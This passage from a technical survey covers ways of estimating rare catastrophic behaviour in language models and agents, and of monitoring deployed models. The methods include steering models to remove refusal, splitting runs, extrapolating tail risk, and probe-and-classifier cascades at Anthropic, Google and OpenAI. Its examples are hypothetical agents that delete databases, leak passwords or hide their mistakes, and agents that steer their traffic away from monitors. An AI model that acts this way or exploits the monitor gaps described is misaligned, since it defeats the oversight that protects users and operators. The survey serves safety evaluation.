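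Suppose the original agent deletes a database in one run in 10,000, and the modified agent does so in one run in five. If the modification makes every run that ends in deletion more likely by the same factor, each of these runs has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. About 20 of 100 runs of the modified agent end in deletion, so the estimated deletion rate for the original agent is 20 × 0.0005/100, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original agent directly would take about 200,000 runs to produce 20 deletions.

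The estimate is correct on average if the modified agent can produce every catastrophe that the original can, but it may still be unreliable. Suppose the original agent also leaks passwords in one run in 50,000, and the modification happens to halve that rate. Each leak then has a weight of 2. In 1,000 runs of the modified agent, there is a 99% chance of seeing no leak, which makes the estimate about 17% too low. In the remaining 1% of cases, a single leak makes the estimate about 17 times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the weights of observed runs cannot reveal harmful paths that nobody sampled.

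Long outputs make the problem worse because a run's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the modified model makes each token of a 500-token answer 1% less likely, the run's weight is about 150.

### Steering a language model towards harm

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to measure how often language models give harmful answers. They averaged a model's internal activations separately over 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones. The difference between the averages is a direction associated with refusal, and removing part of it from the activations makes the model refuse less often.

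A strongly steered model gives many harmful answers, but the original model may almost never write them. The researchers kept the steered model close to the original in two ways. They mixed the original model's token probabilities into the steered model's, and they let the steered model write only the start of an answer before the original model took over. They sampled answers under many random combinations of these settings, then picked the combination that gave the highest probability to the harmful answers they found, weighted by how likely the original model was to write each one.

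The researchers tested the method on 313 harmful requests and five open-weight models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests had at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to produce similar estimates. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The researchers also measured how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts in response to innocent questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger when the behavior was rarer.

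The researchers could check their estimates only against 10,000 plain samples per request. If ten of those answers are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. They left out requests with no harmful answer among the 10,000, so the comparison supports estimates down to about one in 10,000. They also report much smaller figures, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, which are too small to check by plain sampling. The judge model's mistakes about which answers are harmful add further error, because the weights correct only for the steering.

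Small changes in wording had a large effect on how likely a model was to give a harmful answer. Another model rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. Plain sampling confirmed the general pattern. With 100 samples per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the rewrites with the highest estimates. A training set with only one wording of each task could therefore miss most of the danger.

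Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason at length first, but they describe how to extend the method to conversations. The probabilities of the user's replies and of an agent's tool outputs cancel out of the weights, because both models face the same user and tools. The developer still needs to simulate the users and tools so that a steered agent doesn't cause real harm.

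### Rarer events

Choosing the settings for steering requires some harmful answers, which are hard to find if the event is rare enough. Yang and colleagues avoid this by training a copy of the model to raise a related signal that they can measure on every run. If the event is an agent that gains extra permissions and deletes data, the signal might be the probability of the delete command. Many of the runs will lack the permissions, but that only wastes samples. A signal that leaves out some ways of deleting data is more dangerous, because the copy may almost never use them.

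The tests covered more than 300 events on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events that depend on particular tokens and have probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training. On the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were within a factor of about 16, on average. That is precise enough to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a billion, but too imprecise for an alarm threshold.

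*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which changes parts of existing outputs step by step to move them towards the rare event. When Yang and colleagues tested it on events rarer than about one in 100,000, it found none.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting leaves the agent unchanged and restarts it from prefixes that are already on the way to a catastrophe. Parulekar and Liu (2026) explain in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this method turns one tiny probability into a product of larger ones.

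Suppose a catastrophe requires an agent to obtain administrator rights, then disable the backups, then delete the records. Each step has a 1% chance once the previous one has happened, so the overall probability is one in a million. A developer starts 1,000 runs, and about ten obtain administrator rights. The developer copies those ten runs from that point until there are 1,000, then continues each copy separately. About ten of these disable the backups. The developer copies and continues those in the same way, and about ten delete the records. The estimated probability of catastrophe is 10/1,000 × 10/1,000 × 10/1,000, or one in a million, after 3,000 partial runs.

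These ten catastrophes provide less information than ten independent ones, because many share the same prefix. All three stages also add error to the estimate, giving a combined relative standard error of about 55%. Plain sampling with ten million runs has a relative standard error of 32%. Matching that takes about 9,000 partial runs, if all prefixes at the same stage are equally likely to go further.

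This version finds only catastrophes that pass through the chosen stages. If the agent can also delete the records with a single unexpected command, a developer who continues only the runs with administrator rights will miss that catastrophe. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that keeps some prefixes of every kind. At regular intervals, it sorts the prefixes into groups and gives each group the same number of copies. If 98 of 100 prefixes look ordinary and two look suspicious, it continues 50 copies from each group. Each ordinary copy then has a weight of 0.98/50 and each suspicious copy a weight of 0.02/50. The final estimate is correct on average for any grouping, but a bad grouping makes it noisy.

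Liu and colleagues tested this on a small model that writes children's stories, where about one in 80,000 completions of a certain opening is toxic. The best version in their main comparison grouped early prefixes by the model's internal activations and later ones by a toxicity score. It was about 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was only 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling, probably because the early part of a story gives little sign of how it will end. Random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient.

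They also compared splitting with the steering method of Angell and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,024 samples per estimate. In three categories of harmful request, the average splitting estimate was 14% to 26% away from the reference value, compared with 31% to 129% for steering. This is only weak evidence against steering. In two of the three categories, the steered model gave harmful answers less often than the original, so the steering can't have worked as intended. Harmful answers were also too common to test either method well. In one category, the original model answered harmfully 2.6% of the time, and plain sampling with 1,024 samples would have given estimates with about the same spread as splitting.

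Splitting has a clearer advantage when developers redefine harm after sampling. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made the event more than six times as common. Splitting estimates from the old samples were still within 15% of the reference value, while estimates from the two methods whose samples targeted the original event were about 60% too low.

### Learning from weaker agents

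The ideal score for grouping prefixes is the probability of catastrophe, which the monitor is supposed to predict. Yang and colleagues note that training such a scorer on ordinary runs is itself a rare-event problem. A developer might still start with a crude monitor, use it to guide splitting, and train a better monitor on the catastrophes that splitting finds.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) had already found a way around this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. They trained a predictor to estimate the probability that an agent will fail from given starting conditions. Much of the data came from weaker versions of the agent, which fail more often and which the developers already had from training. They then tested the finished agent in the situations the predictor rated most dangerous. In two tests, this method needed 198 and 3,100 times fewer samples to find failures.

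The weak agents only have to fail in roughly the same situations as the finished agent, because running the finished agent in those situations shows whether it fails too. A monitor trained directly on the weak agents' runs would not have this check, and its estimated probabilities of failure would be much too high.

### Correcting for oversampling

A monitor trained on too many catastrophes overestimates their probability, and tail targets can be very sensitive to this error. If a developer oversamples catastrophes tenfold, about 9% of prefix B's completions in the training set end with harm 100, instead of 1%. B's 95% quantile then rises from 0 to 100, and its CVaR for the worst 5% rises from 20 to 100.

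For yes/no harm, Elkan's correction amounts to a shift in log-odds after training. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). By Bayes' rule, the odds of catastrophe after a prefix are the base-rate odds multiplied by a factor that depends on what the prefix contains. Oversampling changes only the base-rate odds, as long as the added catastrophes are typical ones. If catastrophes make up a share s of the training set and a share b of real runs, the correction is

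real log-odds = trained log-odds − log[ s(1 − b) / ((1 − s)b) ].

For s = 50% and b = 0.01%, this subtracts log 9,999, or about 9.2, from the log-odds of every prefix.

Alternatively, the developer can weight the runs during training. Each catastrophe gets weight b/s, which is 0.0002 in this example, and each harmless run gets (1 − b)/(1 − s), which is about 2. Weighting also works for graded harm and the pinball loss, which a single shift can't correct.

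Neither correction is right if the developer oversamples some catastrophes more than others, as steering usually does. Each run then needs its own weight, p(x)/q(x). But only the part of the weight that comes from the completion matters for a monitor. If the steered model writes a prefix and the original model writes the rest, the endings occur at their natural rate for that prefix, so the developer can label the prefix with the outcome without any correction.

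For example, a steered agent might ask for administrator rights in half of its runs, after which the original agent takes over. If 1% of the runs with that request end in catastrophe, 1% is the correct risk after the request. The same runs would greatly overstate the risk before the request, so the earlier prefix needs weights. Splitting also gives the correct risk after a prefix without weights, because it copies prefixes but always continues them with the original agent. Both methods can therefore give a monitor many dangerous prefixes without distorting what follows them.

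### Estimates without examples

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares importance sampling with a method that needs no example of the rare event. Wu and Hilton fed random inputs to language models with one, two and four layers and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top choice. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They had measured these probabilities with about four billion samples, while the estimation methods could use only 65,536 samples.

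The method without examples splits each of the model's internal activations into two parts and treats the parts as independent. By combining every first part with every second part, it turns 65,536 real activations into about four billion artificial ones, some of which produce the rare token. The method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling.

Wu and Hilton still see a use for such methods, because finding an example can be practically impossible. If a model computes a cryptographic hash, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to calculate by treating the hash as random.

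In later work, Angell et al. and Yang et al. keep the prompt fixed and study the randomness in the model's answers, which is closer to a monitor's task. Parulekar and Liu keep the original task but use splitting on the model's activations. They found that importance sampling often returned an estimate of exactly 0 for the rarest tokens, while the independence assumption mainly led to overestimates. When they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting was more accurate than the independence method on two of the three models and nearly tied with it on the third. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, the independence method could score better because it tended to overestimate.

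### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory uses moderately large values to estimate how common much larger ones are. For many distributions, the amount y by which a value exceeds a high threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution, in which

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ measures the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ measures how heavy the tail is. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes the exponential distribution, exp(−y/σ). A positive ξ gives a power-law tail with exponent a = 1/ξ, so the mean is infinite once ξ reaches 1.

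In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used extreme value theory to forecast, from a small test, how dangerous the worst prompt in a large deployment would be. For each prompt, they measured the probability p that the model produces a given harmful output, then converted it to the score −log(−log p). They assumed the highest scores have an exponential (Gumbel) tail, which means that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it.

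Suppose the most dangerous 1% of prompts have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. Under this rule, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds. The forecast is therefore about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, for the most dangerous 0.01% and about 1.7% for the most dangerous 0.001%.

The researchers tested this with prompts that asked four models for instructions on 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some were much further off. The average error was about two orders of magnitude with 100 prompts and about 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20, with 1,000. Forecasts from a log-normal distribution fitted to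 all the prompts had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. These log-normal forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out other harmful answers. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a way to measure the probability of any harmful answer with less computation, and Angell and colleagues later provided such a method. The forecasts also depend on the test prompts coming from the same distribution as the real ones. They can help a developer estimate how many dangerous prompts to expect, but they don't identify those prompts, so a monitor still needs other training data.

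### Extrapolating CVaR

Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, used the generalized Pareto distribution to estimate CVaR. If a share r of outcomes exceeds the threshold u, the CVaR of a smaller worst share α is

u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + ((r/α)^ξ − 1)/ξ].

Suppose 10% of completions from a prefix cause harm above 20, and their harm exceeds 20 by an average of 10. A developer wants the CVaR of the worst 0.1%. The formula gives about 76 with ξ = 0, and about 163 with ξ = 0.4 and the same average excess. The answer therefore depends heavily on the shape parameter ξ, which the developer has to infer from about 100 rollouts. If the harm scale ends at 100, the higher answer is also impossible.

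A lower threshold provides more data for estimating the shape, but the formula may not fit there. Pérez Mendoza and Godin used statistical tests to choose a threshold between the 80th and 99th percentiles, and used the ordinary CVaR estimate if no threshold fit. They trained a neural network to limit a bank's losses on an option whose price can occasionally jump. The training objective was the CVaR of the worst 0.1% of losses, which they estimated either from the formula or directly from those losses.

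On 100,000 ordinary market scenarios, the two networks performed almost equally. On 3,000 scenarios from the most extreme 0.1%, the network trained with the formula had an average loss of 10.0 and a largest loss of 84, compared with 17.5 and 114 for the other network. The advantage held when the number of training scenarios varied from 50,000 to 400,000. But in an earlier comparison, the two methods reached a similar CVaR after about 20 rounds of training, so the formula did not clearly improve the quantity it was meant to minimize. The researchers trained the networks to act, not to predict, and did not measure the accuracy of the CVaR estimates in the market experiment.

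Their estimate of ξ is always below 0.5, so the method can't represent power-law tails with an exponent of 2 or less. It would underestimate the CVaR of Taleb's illustrative tail, which has an exponent of 1.15. The method also needs graded harm scores, because yes/no labels contain no moderate values to extrapolate from.

### Catastrophes with a different cause

Extrapolation fails most seriously when the worst harms arise in a different way from the moderate ones. Suppose an agent processes orders, and the harm from its delays follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2. It also deletes the customer database in one run in 100,000, causing harm of 10,000. A developer who samples 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of seeing no deletion. The data then fit an exponential tail, and a statistical test is unlikely to reject it. The extrapolated CVaR for the worst 0.01% of runs is about 20, but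 the true value is about 1,020 because deletions make up a tenth of those runs.

More data on delays would not help, because long delays carry no information about deletions. The theory applies only above a high enough threshold, and in this example any such threshold is higher than all the observed harms.

Methods that produce real catastrophes can also yield misleading examples, because the same harmful action can have different causes. A weak agent may delete files because it misreads a folder name, while a stronger one may delete them to hide a mistake. Removing a model's tendency to refuse makes harmful answers to harmful requests more common, but it may have little effect on how often an agent misunderstands a harmless request. A monitor trained on catastrophes with one cause could miss those with another.

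Developers can estimate the risk from each known cause separately, using a different steering method or set of stages for each, and then add the results. For causes that nobody has thought of, they have to rely on ordinary runs of the unmodified agent. Ten million such runs without a catastrophe would show with 95% confidence only that the total risk per run is below about one in 3.3 million.

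## What do monitors of deployed language models predict, and how early can they see harm?

The monitors that AI companies run on real traffic mostly look for harm that has already begun. Such monitors are easier to train and check than forecasters of rare catastrophes, but they can't raise an alarm as early.

### Harm so far and harm to come

A monitor can estimate whether the run so far (the prefix) already contains harm or whether the full run will contain harm by the time it ends. Suppose an agent has caused no harm yet, and the only remaining risk is a 30% chance that it leaks a password in its next message. A perfect detector of existing harm scores this prefix 0, while a perfect predictor of harm by the end of the run scores it 0.3. If the agent leaks the password, both scores rise to 1.

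The labels usually determine whether a monitor learns to detect harm that has already happened or predict harm to come. Marking the point in each run where harm begins produces a detector, while labeling every prefix with the final outcome of its run produces a predictor. ProbGuard, which learned the share of unsafe rollouts, is a predictor, and so are the classifiers that Ruan and colleagues used to stop agents that were going to fail.

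*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. The probe reads them at the last token of the input, just before the agent starts to write, and predicts whether the next reply will reveal a protected value. A correct alarm comes just early enough to block that reply.

Detecting harm that has already occurred has practical advantages over forecasting it. A reviewer can check an alarm by reading the prefix, whereas the outcome of a single run can't show whether a 30% forecast was right. The correct score also doesn't depend on what the model would write next, so an update to the model should matter less. But the alarm can't come before the harm. This may be acceptable for a long answer with dangerous instructions, because stopping the answer after its first sentence withholds the rest, but a late alarm is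 useless against a single command that deletes a database.

Developers can gain some lead time by counting preparations for harm as harm. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes a monitor that does this, ChainWatch, which matches an agent's tool calls to the six stages of a typical cyberattack. An alarm at the second stage detects a step that has already happened, but it also warns of the later stages. Accidents often have no such stages, so this approach is better suited to deliberate attacks.

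### A loss that ignores harmless openings

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic present a system that guards the company's Claude models by detecting harm in the text so far. It looks for detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Part of the system is a linear probe that scores an answer as the model writes it. Each training label covers a whole exchange, meaning a prompt and its answer, so the labels don't show where in an answer the harm begins.

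Suppose two exchanges share a harmless opening, and then one turns harmful and the other doesn't. As in the phone-repair example, ordinary cross-entropy pushes the opening's score towards 0.5, which is the correct forecast of whether harm will follow. Cunningham and colleagues treat that score as an error because the opening itself contains nothing harmful.

They change the target by giving the positions in an exchange different weights. Let z_t be the average of the probe's raw scores, in log-odds, over the last 16 tokens up to position t. Let y be the label of the whole exchange and σ the function that turns log-odds into a probability. The loss is

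Σ w_t × cross-entropy(y, σ(z_t)), with w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ),

where both sums run over all positions in the exchange that have a full window of 16 tokens. The positive number τ controls how unequal the weights are. As τ approaches 0, only the most suspicious position counts, and as τ grows, all positions count equally. The researchers used τ = 1.

A small example shows how the weights remove the warning. Suppose a harmful and a harmless exchange each have ten positions. The first five are the same in both and have log-odds of 0, or a probability of 50%. The last five have log-odds of +4 in the harmful exchange and −4 in the harmless one. Each of the first five positions then has a weight of 1/(5 + 5e⁴), or about 0.4%, in the harmful exchange, because the later positions take nearly all the weight. In the harmless exchange, each has a weight of 1/(5 + 5e⁻⁴), or about 20%.

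The harmless exchange therefore has about 55 times as much influence on the opening's score. With these weights fixed, cross-entropy is lowest at a score of 1/56, or about 2%, instead of 50%. The imbalance grows as the score falls, so further training lowers the score even more.

The weights also suit the way the system raises alarms. A single flag blocks the rest of an answer, so one confident mistake is enough to spoil a harmless exchange. The loss gives such a mistake a large weight and a large penalty. The 16-token average also helps by preventing a single token's stray high score from setting off the alarm.

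The score of 50% partly reflects the example's mix of one harmful exchange for each harmless one. If only one in 10,000 real exchanges with this opening turned harmful, the true probability of harm would be 0.01%. Elkan's correction for oversampling would also lower the opening's score, but would keep it above the scores of safer openings. The softmax-weighted loss pushes the scores of all harmless openings towards 0, so it loses much of the ranking that an early warning needs.

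### Tests of the loss

The researchers tested versions of the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get weapons information from a model. They set each version's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot use. The attacks succeeded most often against a probe with neither the weights nor the averaging. Adding either one helped, and adding both worked best. The best window was about 16 tokens long.

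The combination also outperformed a loss that uses the highest score so far as the prediction at each position. That loss is closer to the alarm rule, but each update trains only the highest-scoring position, which can make learning difficult. A version that moved gradually from ordinary scores to the highest score also did worse than the softmax weights.

These tests don't measure lead time. The researchers counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point in the answer, even near the end, and they acknowledge that this may underestimate the attacks' success. A loss that trained the classifier to flag attacks earlier, but not to catch more of them, would have scored no better in this comparison.

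The averaging causes a small delay. If the raw log-odds jump from −6 to +6 when the harm begins, a 16-token average first rises above 0 at the ninth harmful token. The deployed probe uses an exponential moving average instead, which is simpler to compute and has a similar delay. This delay matters little in a long answer, but a short destructive command can be complete by the ninth token.

Losing the warnings that come before harm is more serious for agents. Suppose half of the runs with a certain opening end with the agent deleting records. A monitor that predicts future harm would score the opening at 50%, and an operator could then withdraw the agent's permission to delete. A probe trained with the softmax-weighted loss would ideally score the same opening near 0.

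### Constitutional Classifiers++ in production

In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second classifier, a further-trained version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then decides using a weighted average of the log-odds from the probe and the classifier, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Combining a probe with a separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, apparently because their mistakes overlapped less.

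Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. An earlier generation of the system had refused 0.38%, but the researchers' own version of that generation refused 0.073%, so part of the drop came before the new design.

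| System | High-risk successes | Attempts | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Added computation, relative to last generation | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

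A high-risk success is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Nobody found an attack on the final system that worked for all eight questions. The system had one high-risk success, which is too few to rank it above its predecessors, though the reduction in cost is much clearer. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would be about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the other three systems' observed rates.

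The probe also limits the final system's catch rate, because the second classifier receives only the exchanges that the probe sends to it. If the probe sends 95% of harmful exchanges and the system then flags 95% of those, it catches about 90% overall. A better second classifier can raise this to at most 95%.

### Averages and maximums over a long context

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes on long texts in which only a tiny part is harmful. The probes test prompts to Google's Gemini models for requests for help with cyberattacks. They use only the prompt, so they produce a result before the model writes anything.

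A simple probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose its alarm threshold is 0, a harmful passage of 100 tokens scores +5 per token, and all other text scores −1 per token. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is +2, so the probe raises an alarm. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is −0.94, so the probe misses the same passage, even though the maximum score is still +5.

Taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely on longer texts, because they have more tokens that could score high by chance. Suppose one harmless token in 100,000 scores +5 or more, independently of the others. A harmless prompt of 200 tokens then has a 0.2% chance of at least one such score. The chance is 9.5% for 10,000 tokens and 63% for 100,000.

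Kramár and colleagues therefore also tried averaging token scores over short windows and taking the highest average. With a window of ten tokens, a single stray +5 among scores of −1 gives an average of only −0.4, while the harmful passage still reaches +5. Their version gives some tokens in each window more weight than others. Their MultiMax design learns several scores for each token, takes the maximum of each score across the text and adds these maximums. It did better on long prompts than probes that average over the whole text.

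These averages are taken over the tokens of one prompt, whereas an expected-value target averages over the possible completions of a prefix. The Gemini probes use ordinary cross-entropy, so their target is the probability that the prompt is harmful. A probe that averages over tokens has the same target but often can't represent the right answer for a long text. Replacing the average with a maximum therefore corrects an estimation problem but doesn't make the probe a tail-risk monitor.

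The researchers trained and tuned the probes without long prompts because training on them would have cost more than ten times as much for similar results. The best probes classified the prompts about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did when instructed to, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much.

They also built a cascade that relies on the probe alone when its score is very low or very high and sends the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It sent about 8% of cases to Flash and had a lower error rate than Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. The error rate gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, which is sensible for a product with many harmless users. An operator worried about rare catastrophes would weight misses more heavily and might send more of the low-scoring cases to Flash.

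Google DeepMind has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues caution that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### OpenAI's layers and the search for misses

OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents began with a review that gave no lead time. In March, Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the company's system read coding agents' sessions after they had ended. GPT-5.4 Thinking examined the agents' tool use and internal reasoning and sent suspicious sessions to human reviewers. Such a review can stop a harmful pattern from recurring, but it can't prevent the first case.

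By late October, OpenAI had a system with four automated layers, in order: activation probes, a model that reviews behavior, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People then respond, and OpenAI wants them to be able to intervene before an incident escalates. The order saves compute in the same way as the cascades at Anthropic and Google, where a monitor that needs little compute reads everything and monitors that need more read only a selection.

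OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming and audits of current internal traffic. Recorded incidents give a biased estimate of the miss rate because they include only the incidents someone noticed. An audit can reveal other misses if it includes a random sample of runs that raised no alarm.

Suppose a monitor reads a million runs and flags 1,000, of which reviewers confirm 50 as harmful. The reviewers then read 3,000 random runs from the other 999,000 and find no harm. With 95% confidence, less than about 0.1% of the unflagged runs are harmful. That could still be nearly 1,000 runs, so the monitor may have missed anywhere from 0 to about 95% of all harmful runs. To show that it missed at most 50%, the reviewers would have to read about 60,000 unflagged runs and find no harm.

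Reading more of the runs that scored just below the threshold would find misses faster, as long as reviewers weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. But the greatest uncertainty would remain, because a catastrophe of a kind that the monitor doesn't recognize at all would probably get a low score, and there are too many low-scoring runs to read.

Audits of monitored traffic also provide no information about traffic the monitor doesn't cover. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluation organization METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring covered only traffic from Claude Code, its coding tool, and missed all calls to subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for part of a task. OpenAI has said that its own monitoring misses less than 0.1% of traffic.

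Even a share that small can matter when harm is rare. In a million runs, 0.1% is 1,000 runs, which could easily include all ten catastrophes in the earlier example, especially if an agent can steer its own traffic away from the monitor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes having outside evaluators test whether agents can do this, and checking coverage separately for the most consequential activity, such as work with model weights or production systems.

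### How much the start of an answer reveals

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how well classifiers recognize a harmful answer from its opening. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Another language model labeled the 41,944 answers, marking an answer as harmful if the answer complied with a malicious intent. On a sample of 1,050 answers, its labels agreed with those of each of two human annotators more than 92% of the time.

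The prompt alone was a poor predictor of the outcome. The source datasets labeled 53% of the prompts as malicious, but only 3.7% of the answers were harmful. Of the 509 prompts that led to at least one harmful answer, 159 led to harmful answers from exactly one model and only 18 from all seven. Some of these differences between models may be due to chance, since each model answered each prompt only once.

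The researchers trained five classifiers on full answers and tested them on the openings of answers. They measured performance by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes the share of alarms that are correct across different catch rates. Random guessing would score about 0.036 here. Given the first 30% of an answer, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their AUPRC on full answers.

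This percentage exaggerates how much they learned from the opening. Most of the classifiers had a large part of their performance before the answer began:

| Classifier | AUPRC, prompt alone | AUPRC, prompt and full answer | First as a share of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 65% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 71% |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 55% |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 72% |
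| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 6% |

Llama Guard 3 gives the clearest evidence of early detection. Its AUPRC rose from about 0.05 with the prompt alone to about 0.78 with the first 30% of the answer included, so nearly all of that gain must come from the answer. The other four guards may base their scores mainly on the prompt. Such a guard can appear to detect harm early on a benchmark and still block a polite refusal because the question was dangerous. Developers can check for this by comparing a guard's scores on a refusal and a harmful answer to the same prompt.

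The opening reveals so much because the label depends on whether the model complies, and a model usually refuses or begins to comply in its first few words. In one of the paper's illustrations, one answer begins with a refusal and the other with "Sure!". A classifier that reads these words is doing something close to detecting harm already present, rather than predicting later harm. By contrast, an agent that deletes a database at step 40 may have given no comparable sign at step 12, 30% of the way through.

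A running monitor also can't be applied at 30% of an answer, because the answer's final length is still unknown. If refusals tend to be short, 30% of a refusal is only a few words, so the classifier can use the excerpt's length to help identify refusals, which it could not do in deployment. Tests at fixed numbers of tokens would avoid this problem.

Training monitors to judge partial answers might allow earlier decisions. Mishra and colleagues cite a streaming monitor whose developers labeled 29,000 prompt-answer pairs token by token. It reached a macro-F1 of at least 0.95, averaged over harmful and harmless cases, after about 18% of the tokens on average. The token-level labels again describe harm in the text so far, so this monitor too detects harm quickly rather than forecasting it.

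Mishra and colleagues did not run a monitor that stops answers, so they could not count how many safe answers it would interrupt or how much harmful text would appear first. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common harmful answers are. On full answers, Llama Guard 3 caught 88% of the harmful ones, and 75% of its alarms were correct, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 1.1%. If only one answer in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than one in 100 of its alarms would be correct.

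Acting on a good early prediction can still do harm. Gao cites work on a critic with an AUC of 0.94 that could still lower agents' success rate when it intervened. Stopping or redirecting a run can ruin a task that would have succeeded, and measures of prediction don't count these failures.

### Dilution by missing information

Even a perfect monitor can't separate runs that look the same to it. Suppose 1,000 agent runs share an opening. In ten of them, the agent has misread a folder name, and half of those ten will end in a catastrophe with harm 100. The other 990 runs are safe. If nothing in the opening shows which runs contain the mistake, the correct probability of catastrophe for all 1,000 is

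(10 × 50% + 990 × 0%) / 1,000 = 0.5%.

Ten of the runs still have a 50% risk, but the monitor can report only the average risk across runs it can't tell apart.

A tail target doesn't recover the missing information. The mean harm after this opening is 0.5, and the CVaR for the worst 5% is 10. Both would be the same for an opening after which every run had a 0.5% risk of catastrophe. A belief quantile could distinguish the two openings, as with the unfamiliar script earlier, but it would also give all 1,000 runs the same score. An operator could use a tail target to prioritize the whole group over a nuisance that is certain to happen, but this would flag 995 harmless runs for every five catastrophes.

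Waiting helps if the dangerous runs gradually become easier to tell apart from the others. Suppose 100 of the runs later open a folder of backups, including all ten with the mistake. Of those 100, 20 then prepare a delete command, and these 20 still include all ten with the mistake.

| When the alarm comes | Runs flagged | Risk in each flagged run | Reviews per catastrophe prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
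| After the shared opening | 1,000 | 0.5% | 200 |
| After the agent opens the backups | 100 | 5% | 20 |
| After the agent prepares the command | 20 | 25% | 4 |

The early alarm gives reviewers the most time but creates 50 times as much work as the late one. Better training can bring a monitor closer to these figures, but it can't improve on them while the inputs stay the same.

New inputs can improve a monitor's early predictions without reducing lead time. Suppose a probe of the agent's activations fires in 80% of the runs with the misread folder and in 2% of the others. After the shared opening, it would select about 28 runs with an average risk of 14%. Reviewing those runs would prevent four of the five catastrophes, with about seven reviews for each one prevented.

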